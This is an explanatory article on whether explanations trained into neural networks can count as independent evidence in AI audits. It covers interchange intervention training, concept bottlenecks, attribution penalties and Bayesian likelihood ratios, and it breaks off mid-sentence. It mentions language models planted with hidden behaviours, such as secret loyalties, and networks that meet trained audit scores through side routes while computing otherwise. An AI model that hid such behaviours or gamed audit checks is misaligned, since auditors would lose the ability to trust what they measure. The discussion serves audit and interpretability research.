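# Can an explanation trained into an AI model still serve as independent evidence when the model is audited?

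## What is a trained-in explanation, and what would an auditor want from it?

A trained-in explanation is a human-readable description of how a neural network works that its developers trained it to match. The developers write the description first, often as a short list of steps or a simple program, and then adjust the network until its inner workings fit. Most explanations of neural networks are instead post-hoc. The network learns its task without a description to match, and researchers then study it to work out what it does.

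The difference matters to auditors because developers train a network to agree with a trained-in explanation, but not with a post-hoc one. It is therefore not obvious how much an auditor learns from finding that a network agrees with its trained-in explanation.

### Weights, activations and algorithms

A neural network is a program that consists almost entirely of numbers. It turns an input, such as an image, into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products, and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer produces the output. During training, an optimisation procedure repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error with a formula called the loss, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the error. After training, the weights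 stay fixed. The intermediate numbers that the layers compute for a particular input are called activations, and they change with every input. *Weight Oracles* (2026), which explores whether a language model can learn to read another network's weights, makes the same distinction between activations, which are internal states during a single run, and the static weights, which hold what the network has learned to do.

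Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares a network's weights to a compiled computer program and its activations to the program's memory. A machine can run a compiled program, but a person can read very little of it because the variable names are gone. To understand the program, a person must work out which parts of memory form a variable and what each variable represents. Until then, even an instruction like y = x + 5 is meaningless. Networks present nearly the same problem, because a weight only determines how some activations affect later ones. Solving it would be very useful, since a programmer who understands the code can predict what a program will do on far more inputs than anyone could try.

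Describing a network's algorithm means naming the quantities it computes along the way, locating each one in the activations, and explaining how each depends on the others. Mechanistic interpretability attempts this on finished networks. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines it as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), many researchers assume that activations encode variables, that successive layers combine these variables in structured circuits, and that the circuits add up to algorithms a person could at least partly describe. The same paper considers the field still largely qualitative. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) states that no precise notion of a valid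 interpretation exists.

A trained network may also have no short description for an auditor to find. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) includes a theorem that most large programs have no succinct algorithmic description, and it suggests that the same is true of generic settings of a network's weights. Training does not pick weights at random, so the theorem doesn't settle whether any particular trained network has a short description, but it means an auditor can't assume that one exists.

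Training an explanation in is attractive partly because developers who want a network with a short description can push it towards one. Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* that choosing a suitable architecture (the arrangement of the layers) is not enough. Engineers can lay out a network so that its layers mirror the steps of a known algorithm, but ordinary training may still move the weights to values with no clear relation to that algorithm. The description then fits the architecture in general but gives little information about the trained network. The training itself therefore has to keep the network close to the description. Interchange intervention training, for example, does this by rewarding a network for reacting to internal changes as the description predicts.

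### The digit-pointer task

The running example is MNIST-PVR, a task from the family that Zhang, Raghu and colleagues (2021) devised in *Pointer Value Retrieval*. In these tasks, one part of the input determines which other part holds the answer. Here the input is a two-by-two grid of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of such images. The top-left digit is the pointer. If it is 0 to 3, the answer is the top-right digit; if it is 4 to 6, the bottom-left digit; and if it is 7 to 9, the bottom-right digit. For example, if the grid has a 5 at the top left, a 3 at the top right, an 8 at the bottom left and a 1 at the bottom right, the answer is 8.

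The obvious way to do this is to identify each digit, use the first to choose one of the others, and output the chosen digit. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) turns this procedure into a causal model, a small program that specifies which quantities depend on which. The model has one intermediate variable for each of the four digits and a lookup rule that computes the output from them. It doesn't describe how to recognise a handwritten 5, because an oracle supplies the label. A network could therefore match the causal model perfectly while the part that reads handwriting remained as opaque as before.

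The toy task suits the question because it has a right answer, a one-line description, and many ways to get answers right without following the description. A network that ignored the pointer and always reported the top-right digit would score about 46% if all digits were equally common. The pointer selects that corner 40% of the time, and the digits would match by coincidence in a tenth of the other cases. Another network might memorise a table of digit combinations and never use the pointer to locate a digit.

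### Probes, interventions and faithfulness

Suppose someone has trained a network on this task and wants to know whether the description is true of it. One tool is a probe, a small classifier that tries to read some property from the network's activations. The investigator records activations from many grids, trains the probe to name the top-left digit from them, and tests it on new grids. If the probe succeeds, the activations carry the information, but as Geiger and colleagues note, nothing guarantees that what a probe finds plays any causal part in the network's behaviour. For example, a probe might well find the identity of the pointer in the activations of the network that always reports the top-right digit, although that network makes no use of it.

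An intervention tests whether the network uses the information that the description says it uses. The investigator changes something and watches the output. The change can be to the input. For example, replacing the 5 at the top left of the example grid with a 2 should change the answer from 8 to 3. The change can also be internal, and the standard method is the interchange intervention. The investigator runs the network on a second grid, whose pointer is a 9, and saves the activations that supposedly represent the top-left digit. The investigator then runs the network on the first grid again, replacing its activations with the saved ones. If the description is right, the network should now behave as if the pointer were 9 and report the bottom-right digit of the first grid, which is 1. If it still answers 8, those activations do not have the role that the description gives them.

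Repeating this over many pairs of grids gives the percentage of the time that the network and the description agree. This percentage is one kind of conformity score, a measure of how well a network matches its trained-in explanation. Developers can use the same score as a test, a training target, or both.

People hope such tests will show that the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the way a model reaches its outputs, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false explanation. That may be worse than no explanation, because the judge will rely on it. People can't establish faithfulness by reading and rating explanations, because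 they would already need to understand the model to tell whether an explanation was faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that models designed to be interpretable must pass the same tests as any other, because "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has verified it. They are replying to researchers who hold that such models offer more faithful explanations than post-hoc study can. Their example is attention, a mechanism inside language models that many thought showed what a model was relying on, until later work cast doubt on it. A network therefore still needs testing even if its developer intended to build it to match a description. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect strict faithfulness to be unattainable in practice, since an explanation simplifies and so must be wrong somewhere. They ask instead how faithful an explanation is, for which tasks and on which inputs.

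An auditor may not need complete faithfulness. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues this for the reasoning that OpenAI's models write out before they answer. A model that leaves out the step "2 × 2 = 4" gives an incomplete account of its computation, but a monitor that can fill in the step can still follow the reasoning. The causal model of the digit-pointer task similarly omits handwriting recognition. Whether such an omission matters depends on what the auditor wants to conclude.

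### Three claims that a match might support

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its information is accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. At the highest levels of assurance, the auditor should be confident enough to rule out deception as well as error. Alignment auditing is narrower, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) defines it as investigating AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviours. Auditors can do this with black-box tools, which only send a model inputs and read its outputs, or with white-box tools, which inspect or alter its activations.

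Post-hoc white-box auditing, which examines a model's internals after training, is difficult. Sheshadri and colleagues planted hidden behaviours in 56 language models and had an AI investigator look for them. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat access and in 58.0% with the best black-box tool. No white-box tool did as well. A network that comes with a tested description of its own workings is therefore appealing, and more people will soon have to decide what to make of such a description. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of December 2026. The White House accord they signed does not set detailed technical standards for what an auditor must test, according to National Law Review's *Trump's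 AI Accord*.

An auditor who receives the digit-pointer network, its one-line description and a conformity score of 99% might want to draw any of three different conclusions.

One is that the network computes these steps: it identifies the digits, uses the first to choose, and outputs the chosen one. Interchange interventions test this most directly, because they check whether particular activations play the roles assigned to them in the description. They cover only a sample of cases, because MNIST's 60,000 training images make about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ possible grids, and each intervention needs a pair of grids.

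A stronger conclusion is that nothing else affects the output. Suppose the network has also learned to answer 0 whenever a faint smudge appears in the margin. The description still holds on every clean grid, and the interventions come out as predicted. The smudge acts through a side route, a path by which information reaches the output without passing through the parts that the explanation describes. The stronger conclusion is often the one that matters for safety, since some of the behaviours planted in *AuditBench*, such as secret geopolitical loyalties, may surface only in particular contexts. No number of clean grids can prove that no side route exists, because a single smudged grid would refute it.

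The auditor may care less about how the network works than about whether it will behave acceptably on new inputs. Good results on familiar inputs are weak evidence of this, as the original pointer experiments showed. Zhang and colleagues trained two common image-recognition networks on the task, with no explanation trained in, and both reached 100% on an ordinary test. They then repeated the training but kept certain digits out of certain positions: 1 to 3 never appeared at the top right, 4 to 6 never at the bottom left, and 7, 8, 9 and 0 never at the bottom right. Every digit and every pointer value still occurred somewhere. Both networks again reached 100% on the training grids, but they fell below chance on grids made up of the missing combinations. For example, a pointer of 0 had never gone with an answer of 1, 2 or 3 during training, and the networks had learned to rule those answers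 out when the pointer was 0.

In practice, some of these conclusions can hold while others fail. The network with the smudge habit computes the described steps on clean grids, but something else also affects its output. A network with a large enough memorised table could behave well on every grid it is ever given without computing the steps. A network that follows the description and has no side routes can still fail on new inputs if the handwriting is sloppy enough for it to misread a 7 as a 1. Whether the procedure is acceptable is a separate judgement, because a description can be accurate even if nobody should want a machine to carry out the procedure it describes.

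A high score for a post-hoc explanation would be at least some evidence for the claim about steps, since training did not aim at that score. With a trained-in explanation, the developers did aim at it, so Goodhart's law applies: a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for protecting audit criteria against gaming for much the same reason, but the problem can arise without cheating if an optimiser raises the score by the easiest available means. It is therefore unclear what a match between the network and the description shows when training pushed the network to match.

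## How is an explanation trained into a network?

To train a network to match a description, a developer has to measure the mismatch as a number and add that number to the loss. An auditor may later compute the same number, or a similar one, and mistake a good result for a discovery about the network. The exact quantity that each training method optimises therefore matters.

### Interchange intervention training

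The interchange intervention began as a test. Geiger and colleagues turned it into a training method, interchange intervention training, in a paper first posted in 2021.

The developer first writes down a causal model, such as the one for the digit-pointer task. This model doesn't come from studying the network. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) points out that in this line of work the researcher supplies the structure, then either tests it on a network or imposes it on one.

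The next step is to choose an alignment, written Π, which pairs each variable V in the causal model with a group of neurons Π(V). Geiger and colleagues used ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image-recognition network. They took the activations just after its first pooling step, which shrinks the image, cut them into quadrants, and paired each quadrant with the digit in the same corner of the grid. They arrived at this pairing partly by trial and error, because each quadrant had to sit directly above its own digit and pairings nearer the output were ineffective. So the alignment is a guess that a developer can revise until training succeeds.

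Each training step uses two inputs, a base b and a source s. The causal model gives the answer it would reach on the base if V had the value it takes on the source, and this counterfactual answer becomes the label. The training program then performs the matching interchange intervention on the network, replacing the activations of Π(V). The loss measures the gap between the network's output and the label, summed over pairs:

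L = Σ Loss( C(b; V←s), N(b; Π(V)←s) )

Here C(b; V←s) is the causal model's answer after the swap, and N(b; Π(V)←s) is the network's output after the matching swap. In the earlier example, a 9 from the source replaces the pointer 5 and the label becomes 1, so a network whose top output is still 8 has a large loss. Because the swapped activations came from the run on the source, the correction passes back through both runs, and each run contributes an adjustment to the weights below the swap.

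Geiger and colleagues did this for each of the four digit variables, changing one at a time. They also swapped states between positions, because all four variables hold the same kind of value. For instance, they could replace the base's state for its pointer digit with the source's state for its bottom-left digit. The loss scores only the final answer after a swap and uses no labels for individual quadrants, so the network can encode a 5 in any way that produces the right answers.

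To express success as a percentage, Geiger and colleagues use interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = (number of pairs (b, s) for which C(b; V←s) = κ(N(b; Π(V)←s))) ÷ n²

Here n is the number of possible inputs, and κ converts the network's raw output into an answer, for example by picking the digit with the highest probability. At 100%, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network under the chosen alignment. In practice, researchers estimate the percentage from a random sample of pairs.

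The loss and the accuracy compare the same two things, but the accuracy counts matches, while the loss is a smooth version that gradients can work on. A developer who trains on the loss and then reports the accuracy is therefore reporting how well the training went. *CAuSE* (2025), which uses the same objective to train natural-language explanations of classifiers, describes the training as guaranteeing that matched interventions have analogous effects. But Geiger and colleagues prove a guarantee only for a loss of exactly zero, which they do not expect to reach in general.

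Researchers use the same percentage on finished networks. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how the language model Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, freezes the network and optimises only the alignment, by searching for the directions in the activations whose swaps best reproduce the algorithm's answers. This search can find an alignment that makes the match look better than it is, but unlike interchange intervention training, it can't change how the network works. Two reports of 95% accuracy may therefore mean different things, depending on whether the researchers optimised the network or the alignment.

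The percentage also needs a baseline. On the digit-pointer training data, ResNet18 scored 88.8% after ordinary training, which uses no description. Geiger and colleagues attribute this to the network's architecture, which keeps information from different parts of the image separate. Interchange intervention training raised the score to 99.0%. They also trained classifiers to read each digit from its quadrant, and let this training update the network's own weights. That produced 89.4%, hardly more than ordinary training, so making digits easier to read from the activations did little to make the swaps work.

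### A network small enough to check by hand

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that computes logical AND, which is true only when both inputs are true. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 1 for true and 0 for false, and two hidden units, h₁ and h₂:

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂

h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

output = h₁ + h₂ − 1

A positive output means true. The network outputs 0.05 for (T,T), −0.5 for (T,F), −0.45 for (F,T) and −1 for (F,F), so it classifies all four inputs correctly. In the causal model, V₁ copies x₁, V₂ copies x₂, and the output is true when both are true. The alignment pairs V₁ with h₁ and V₂ with h₂.

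Four inputs make 16 ordered pairs of base and source, and swapping either of two variables gives 32 interventions. With (F,T) as the base and (T,F) as the source, swapping the first variable in the causal model makes V₁ true and leaves V₂ true, so the answer should be true. In the network, the same swap takes h₁ = 0.45 from the source and keeps h₂ = 0.5 from the base, and the output is −0.05, which means false. No ordinary test could have exposed this failure, because no single input produces those two values together.

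The causal model answers true only when h₁ comes from an input with x₁ true and h₂ from an input with x₂ true. That leaves four combinations, shown here with the network's output before and after one training update:

| h₁ comes from | h₂ comes from | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (T,T) | (T,T) | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| (T,T) | (F,T) | 0 | 0.18 |
| (T,F) | (T,T) | 0 | 0.18 |
| (T,F) | (F,T) | −0.05 | 0.13 |

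Every combination arises twice, once by replacing h₁ and once by replacing h₂. Before the update, one of the four combinations gives a negative output and two give exactly zero. If zero counts as false, as Geiger and colleagues' figures require, the network fails on six of 32 interventions, an accuracy of 81.25%. A network that always answered false would still score 75%, because the causal model answers true in only a quarter of the interventions.

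The update uses the failed intervention described above, with true as the label. It produces this network:

h₁ = 0.5012x₁ + 0.05x₂

h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5512x₂

output = 1.0231h₁ + 1.0256h₂ − 0.9488

All 32 interventions now give the right answer, so the accuracy is 100%, and the network still answers the four ordinary inputs correctly.

The two cross-weights, which connect each hidden unit to the input it is not supposed to represent, are still 0.05. A weight receives no correction when its input is zero, and both cross-weights had an input of zero in this update. This is because h₁ was set by the source, where x₂ was false, and h₂ was set by the base, where x₁ was false. As a result, h₁ still responds to x₂ about a tenth as strongly as it responds to x₁, and h₂ still responds to x₁ about a tenth as strongly as it responds to x₂.

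The accuracy does not reflect this because κ keeps only the sign of the output. Since V₁ is true for both (T,T) and (T,F), which of the two supplies h₁ should make no difference. With (F,T) as the base, the network outputs 0.18 in one case and 0.13 in the other, and κ counts both as true. The score could have reached 100% without any change to the hidden units, because raising the constant in the original network from −1 to −0.9 fixes all six failures and leaves the four ordinary answers correct.

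This is consistent with Geiger and colleagues' definition of causal abstraction, which requires only that the answers agree after matching swaps. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) criticises the accuracy measure for using only the high-level model's output under an intervention, and not its variables, mechanisms or causal graph. An auditor who took 100% accuracy to mean that h₁ carries only x₁ would be wrong, even in a network with just two hidden units.

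### Penalising the neurons that the description leaves out

Every hidden unit in the AND network has a counterpart in the causal model. Larger networks have many neurons without one, and interchange intervention training never swaps those. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a network that should compute 3x + 2 with three nodes, only one of which the developer has aligned with the causal model. The network can be perfectly accurate and match the causal model on every swap of the aligned node while the other two nodes still affect the output. For instance, those two might carry x and −x, which cancel whenever both nodes process the same input, as they always do if training swaps only the aligned node.

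Gupta and colleagues' remedy is strict interchange intervention training, which adds a penalty for each unaligned part U:

strictness loss = Σ Loss( y(b), N(b; U←s) )

Here y(b) is the correct answer for the base. In words, replacing the state of U with its state from another input should leave the answer unchanged. Training alternates between the interchange loss, the strictness loss, and a behaviour loss that rewards correct answers when nobody intervenes. In a small set of tests, too little weight on strictness let unaligned parts still influence the answer, and too much made the aligned swaps less accurate. The strictness loss wouldn't help with the AND network, because the unwanted information travels inside the aligned units.

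To try the method, Gupta and colleagues needed networks whose workings they already knew. They started from Tracr, a tool that compiles short programs into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Compiled transformers look artificial because most of their weights are zero, so the researchers trained new transformers to carry out the same computation in the same parts of the network. Their 16 main models were very small, and each performed one simple task.

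Without strictness, swapping the states of parts outside the intended circuit (the components meant to carry out the program) often changed the answer. Strict training reduced this to at most 9% of answers for any such part, and to almost none in most tasks. Replacing a part's activations with their average had similarly little effect.

When the activations were set to zero instead, the typical part outside the circuit still had no effect in 15 of the 16 tasks. In the remaining task, half of the outside parts each changed at least 75% of the answers. Gupta and colleagues say this may mean the circuits are not entirely true, but they also note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable. Their loss may explain the result, because it pushes an unaligned part to have the same effect on every input in the training distribution. Swapping in such a part's activations from another of these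 inputs changes nothing, even if the rest of the network depends on that constant effect.

The strictness loss also doesn't constrain what an unaligned part does on kinds of input that are absent from training. If no training grid has a smudge in the margin, a neuron that responds only to smudges can pass every strict swap and still act as a side route when a smudge appears.

Gupta and colleagues trained each main model until two scores reached 100% on validation data, inputs that they kept out of the weight updates. The first score was the ordinary interchange accuracy. The second was the strict version, the percentage of swaps of unaligned parts that leave the answer unchanged. An auditor could later mistake these perfect scores for evidence, but reaching them was the condition for stopping training. The zeroing test was more informative because nobody had trained for it.

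Other researchers now use such networks to test interpretability tools. For *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, researchers trained a six-layer model with the strict method for 70 hours on a single H100 chip, so that they would know in advance which components belonged to the circuit. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) grades circuit-finding methods against the InterpBench networks. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) also uses these networks for grading and describes their circuits as known by construction. It reports applying the training to 30 further candidates and keeping the 8 that passed a reconstruction check. All this work treats the trained-in explanation as the truth and lowers a tool's score for disagreeing with it, so if some of the circuits are not entirely true, some of the scores are wrong.

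### Concept bottlenecks

Interchange intervention training scores the effects of an internal state without labelling its content, whereas concept bottleneck models train an internal state to match human labels. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) split a network into two parts, g and f. The first part, g, reads the input x and predicts a list of concepts that people have chosen and labelled. The second part, f, computes the answer from those predictions alone. For the digit-pointer task, g would name the four digits and f would apply the lookup rule.

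Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training such a model. Independent training fits g to the concept labels and, separately, fits f to the true concepts. Sequential training fits g in the same way and then fits f to the concepts that g predicts. Joint training fits both at once by minimising

L = Σ [ task loss( f(g(x)), y ) + λ · concept loss( g(x), c ) ]

where y is the correct answer, c is the list of true concepts, and λ sets how much the concepts count. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network with a narrow layer in the middle. As λ grows very large, joint training approaches the sequential kind.

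According to *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025), independent training keeps the concepts closest to their human meaning, but f learns from perfect labels and must then work with imperfect predictions. Sequential training avoids this mismatch. Joint training lets the final answer influence the concept values, and *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found that these values then carried information about the answer beyond the concepts themselves.

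Training in all three schemes optimises concept accuracy, the agreement between g's predictions and the labels. Koh and colleagues measured it on more than 36,000 knee X-rays, where the concepts were ten clinical features such as bone spurs and the answer was a grade of arthritis. The concept error was about 0.53, compared with 0.68 for probes used to read the same features from an ordinary network.

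Koh and colleagues then tested whether f used the concepts sensibly. Replacing just two predicted concepts with the values that radiologists had recorded cut the error in the arthritis grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But in a joint model with λ at 0.01, supplying the true concepts made the grades slightly less accurate. The effect also depended on the design of f, since corrections helped less when they replaced a three-layer f with a single linear layer. In the independent and sequential models, this change could not affect concept accuracy because g was the same. They concluded that task accuracy and concept accuracy are not enough to predict whether corrections will help. An auditor who sees only high concept accuracy therefore learns that g reproduces the labels, but very little about how f uses them.

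Unlike the other methods, a strict bottleneck forces all information to pass through the concept layer, and an auditor can confirm this from the architecture without relying on a trained score. However, the answer can use only what fits through that layer, which is a serious limit when the concept list is incomplete. Koh and colleagues considered adding a direct path from input to answer, but pointed out that it would spoil interventions, because the path might also use the concept that someone was trying to change. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes designs that add such a path and then use adversarial training to remove concept information from it. In those designs, keeping concept information from bypassing the concept layer becomes another training objective.

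In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) scaled the approach to Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from the company Guide Labs. They built a library of more than 33,000 concepts, trained an annotator to label text with them, and placed a concept layer just before the model's output. A residual part carries the information that the concepts miss. Steerling-8B's average benchmark performance came within about 10% of that of open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

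Madsen and colleagues also report that their interpretability metrics improved with scale. Models from larger training runs predicted concepts more accurately and routed more of each prediction through the concepts instead of the residual. These are useful engineering results, and they count against the idea that interpretability must involve greater tradeoffs as models grow. They are harder to interpret as audit evidence because the concept loss directly rewards accurate concept prediction, so successful training should improve that metric. Undescribed computation could also still happen in the residual.

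### Penalties on input attributions

A description can also be negative, such as "the answer doesn't depend on the margin of the image." In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) train networks to satisfy such descriptions using input gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each pixel changed very slightly. A map of these gradients is a common form of attribution, an explanation that shows which parts of an input mattered.

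For each training example n, someone marks the pixels that should be irrelevant. The mask Aₙᵢ is 1 where pixel i should not matter and 0 elsewhere. The loss is

L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σᵢ (Aₙᵢ · ∂/∂xₙᵢ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ²

The first term rewards right answers, where ŷₙₖ is the probability the network gives to class k. The second penalises large gradients at the marked pixels, and the third keeps the weights θ small. In most experiments, Ross and colleagues set λ₁ to 1000, which made the penalty about as large as the term for right answers. Because the mask can differ between examples, it could encode part of the digit-pointer rule. On a grid with a 5 at the top left, the mask would cover the top-right and bottom-right digits, neither of which should affect the answer.

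Their clearest demonstration used images of handwritten digits, each with a small grey square added to a random corner. The square's shade depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images but only 55% on the test images, because it had learned to use the square as a shortcut. With the squares masked, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same level the network reached on digits without squares.

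The training optimised the gradient at the masked pixels, which left the attribution map blank over the square. This blank area is weaker evidence that the network ignores the square than the recovery in test accuracy. A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes to the input, and Ross and colleagues call input gradients first-order explanations. A function that jumps between two flat levels still depends on its input, even though its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

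The penalty has another gap because it applies to the sum of the log probabilities over all classes, and the contributions of different classes can cancel. With two classes, they cancel completely wherever the network assigns both the same probability. The penalty is then zero however strongly a masked pixel affects the answer, even though these are the inputs on which a small effect can change the answer.

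## What makes one piece of evidence independent of another?

Developers can train for interchange intervention accuracy, concept accuracy and blank attribution maps. These results may still be useful to an auditor. Their value depends on how often a network that works in some other way would produce the same results, which training can change.

### How much a passed check is worth

The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It is the probability of a result if the explanation is true, divided by the probability of the same result if the explanation is false:

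likelihood ratio = P(pass | faithful) ÷ P(pass | unfaithful)

"Faithful" is shorthand here for a network that its explanation describes accurately enough for the auditor's purposes. Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, set out the standard Bayesian rule for using the ratio:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

A ratio above 1 supports the explanation, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

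The following figures are invented for illustration. Suppose an auditor thinks that 30% of ordinary networks of some type are faithful to a description. A check passes 95% of the faithful networks and 5% of the unfaithful ones, so its ratio is 19. Out of 1,000 networks, 285 of the 300 faithful ones and 35 of the 700 unfaithful ones pass. The probability that a passing network is faithful is therefore 285/320, or about 0.89.

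If developers train networks to pass this check, and unfaithful networks then also pass it 95% of the time, the ratio falls to 1 and a pass no longer helps the auditor tell faithful networks from unfaithful ones. For example, Gupta and colleagues trained each InterpBench network until its scores were perfect, so auditors can't use a perfect score to distinguish a true circuit from a false one.

The training may still make more networks faithful, so that the auditor should start from 0.7 instead of 0.3. The auditor can't learn this from the score and needs some other reason to believe it, such as experience with similar training. It would also be wrong to start from 0.7 because of the training and then multiply the odds by the old ratio of 19, which would give a probability of 0.98. Steele and Werndl describe a similar mistake by a detective who suspects a rich visitor because of an earring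 at the crime scene, then grows more confident by considering the earring again.

A ratio of exactly 1 is an extreme case. If training raised the pass rate of unfaithful networks only to 50%, the ratio would be 1.9 and a pass would increase the probability from 0.7 to 0.82.

To learn more, the auditor can use a test that the developers kept out of training. If 90% of faithful networks and 20% of unfaithful ones pass it, a pass raises the probability that the network is faithful from 0.7 to 0.91, and a failure lowers it to 0.23.

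A second held-out test with the same pass rates would raise the probability to 0.98 if the two tests' errors are independent, meaning that an unfaithful network that passed the first test is no more likely than any other unfaithful network to pass the second. But if 80% of the unfaithful networks that passed the first test also pass the second, the probability rises only to 0.92.

| Check passed | Faithful networks that pass | Unfaithful networks that pass | Likelihood ratio | Probability before | Probability after |
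|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check on an ordinary network | 95% | 5% | 19 | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Same check, after training to pass it | 95% | 95% | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| First held-out test | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Second held-out test, independent errors | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Second held-out test, shared errors | 90% | 80% of those that passed the first | 1.125 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

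Errors like those in the last row can have a simple cause. Suppose a quarter of unfaithful networks have a defect that each test misses 80% of the time, and both tests always catch the other three quarters. Each test then passes 20% of unfaithful networks. But every unfaithful network that passes the first test has this defect, so it has an 80% chance of passing the second. If later tests shared the same weakness, it would take 13 passes in a row to add as much evidence as one pass on a test with independent errors.

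### Fresh samples, different blind spots and unoptimised measures

People call a check independent for at least three reasons: it uses new samples, it has different blind spots from earlier checks, or training did not optimise the quantity it measures. A check can have any one of these properties without the other two.

Repeating a test on new samples guards against a lucky first result. An auditor of the digit-pointer network could draw 1,000 new pairs of grids and repeat the interchange interventions. If the developers' 99% came from an unusually easy set of pairs, the new result would probably be lower. But the auditor would be measuring the same quantity that training pushed up, and the test would miss the same flaws. A network that answers 0 whenever a smudge appears in the margin would do equally well on the new pairs, because none of them has a smudge.

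Checks can also miss different defects without using new samples. For example, a developer can train a network to do well on both Gupta and colleagues' ordinary score and their strict score, then compute both on the same inputs. Each score can detect defects that the other misses, but training has influenced both.

ResNet18 reached 88.8% interchange accuracy after ordinary training, which did not optimise that measure. An auditor could also use the same pairs of grids to measure the average probability that the network gives to the causal model's answer. Training did not optimise this quantity either, but it adds little to the accuracy, because it comes from the same swaps and would miss the same defects.

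Two checks can be independent of each other because they use new samples or have different blind spots. Whether a measure is unoptimised depends instead on how it relates to the training, so the question arises even for an auditor who runs only one check. Confirming that the measure was absent from the loss isn't enough, because training on a closely related quantity can also raise it. Interchange intervention training, for example, raises accuracy in this way.

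An auditor who wants a second test to have independent errors needs to consider why an unfaithful network could have passed the first. New samples will probably expose a network that passed by luck, but they won't help if the test can't detect the network's defect. In that case, the auditor needs a test that can. Statisticians have worked out limits on how often people can reuse held-out data before it loses its value, but only experiments can show how far the errors of different interpretability tools overlap.

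### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers of science have long argued about a similar question, whether evidence supports a theory less if someone built the theory to fit it. In this debate, a theory accommodates evidence its author used to build it and predicts evidence its author did not use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the argument to William Whewell and John Stuart Mill in the nineteenth century. Whewell held that a theory can't correctly predict a surprising result by chance. Mill replied that such successes impress the ignorant and shouldn't carry special weight with scientists.

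The philosopher Ronald Giere argued that facts a theory was built to fit provide no support for it, because they had no chance of refuting it. Deborah Mayo found an ambiguity in this argument. When someone builds a hypothesis from the data, a good fit may be certain whatever the data turn out to be. This doesn't mean the hypothesis would be certain to fit even if it were false. Mayo's example is a class's average test score. A teacher who adds up the scores and divides by the number of students will always get an average that fits the data. But the data strongly support that average, since a wrong figure would not have fitted them.

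Mayo's distinction applies directly to a trained conformity score. Training may guarantee a high score whatever weights the network started with. That guarantee doesn't weaken the score as evidence if a network can score high only by becoming faithful, but the score provides no evidence of faithfulness if unfaithful networks can reach it just as easily, as in the example where the ratio fell to 1.

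Worrall (2006), in *Theory-Confirmation and History*, accepts that scientists rightly use data to build theories, but argues that this use limits what the data can support. In one of his examples, the general theory that light is a wave doesn't specify the wavelength of light from a sodium arc, so a physicist shines the light through two slits, measures the spacing of the bright and dark bands, and calculates the wavelength. The measurement strongly supports the specific claim about sodium light, on the assumption that light is a wave, but it gives no reason to accept the wave theory itself.

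Worrall compares this to a creationist who explains fossils by saying that God made the rocks with those patterns already in them. The fossils support this version of creationism over other versions, but they give no reason to accept creationism in the first place. The wave theory, by contrast, has independent support. Once the physicist has fixed the wavelength, for example, the theory makes definite predictions about what sodium light will do when it passes through a single slit, and experiments can check them. A successful prediction supports the general theory as well as the specific version.

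Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a poor method only when it fails to guard against overfitting, which means fitting a theory to the accidents of a particular data set. They imagine two scientists, Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator. Penny builds a theory from part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie builds a theory from all of it. If both arrive at the same theory, it makes no difference who predicted what. The same is true if others can examine the two theories and compare them directly for fit and simplicity. One such comparison uses a score devised by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike:

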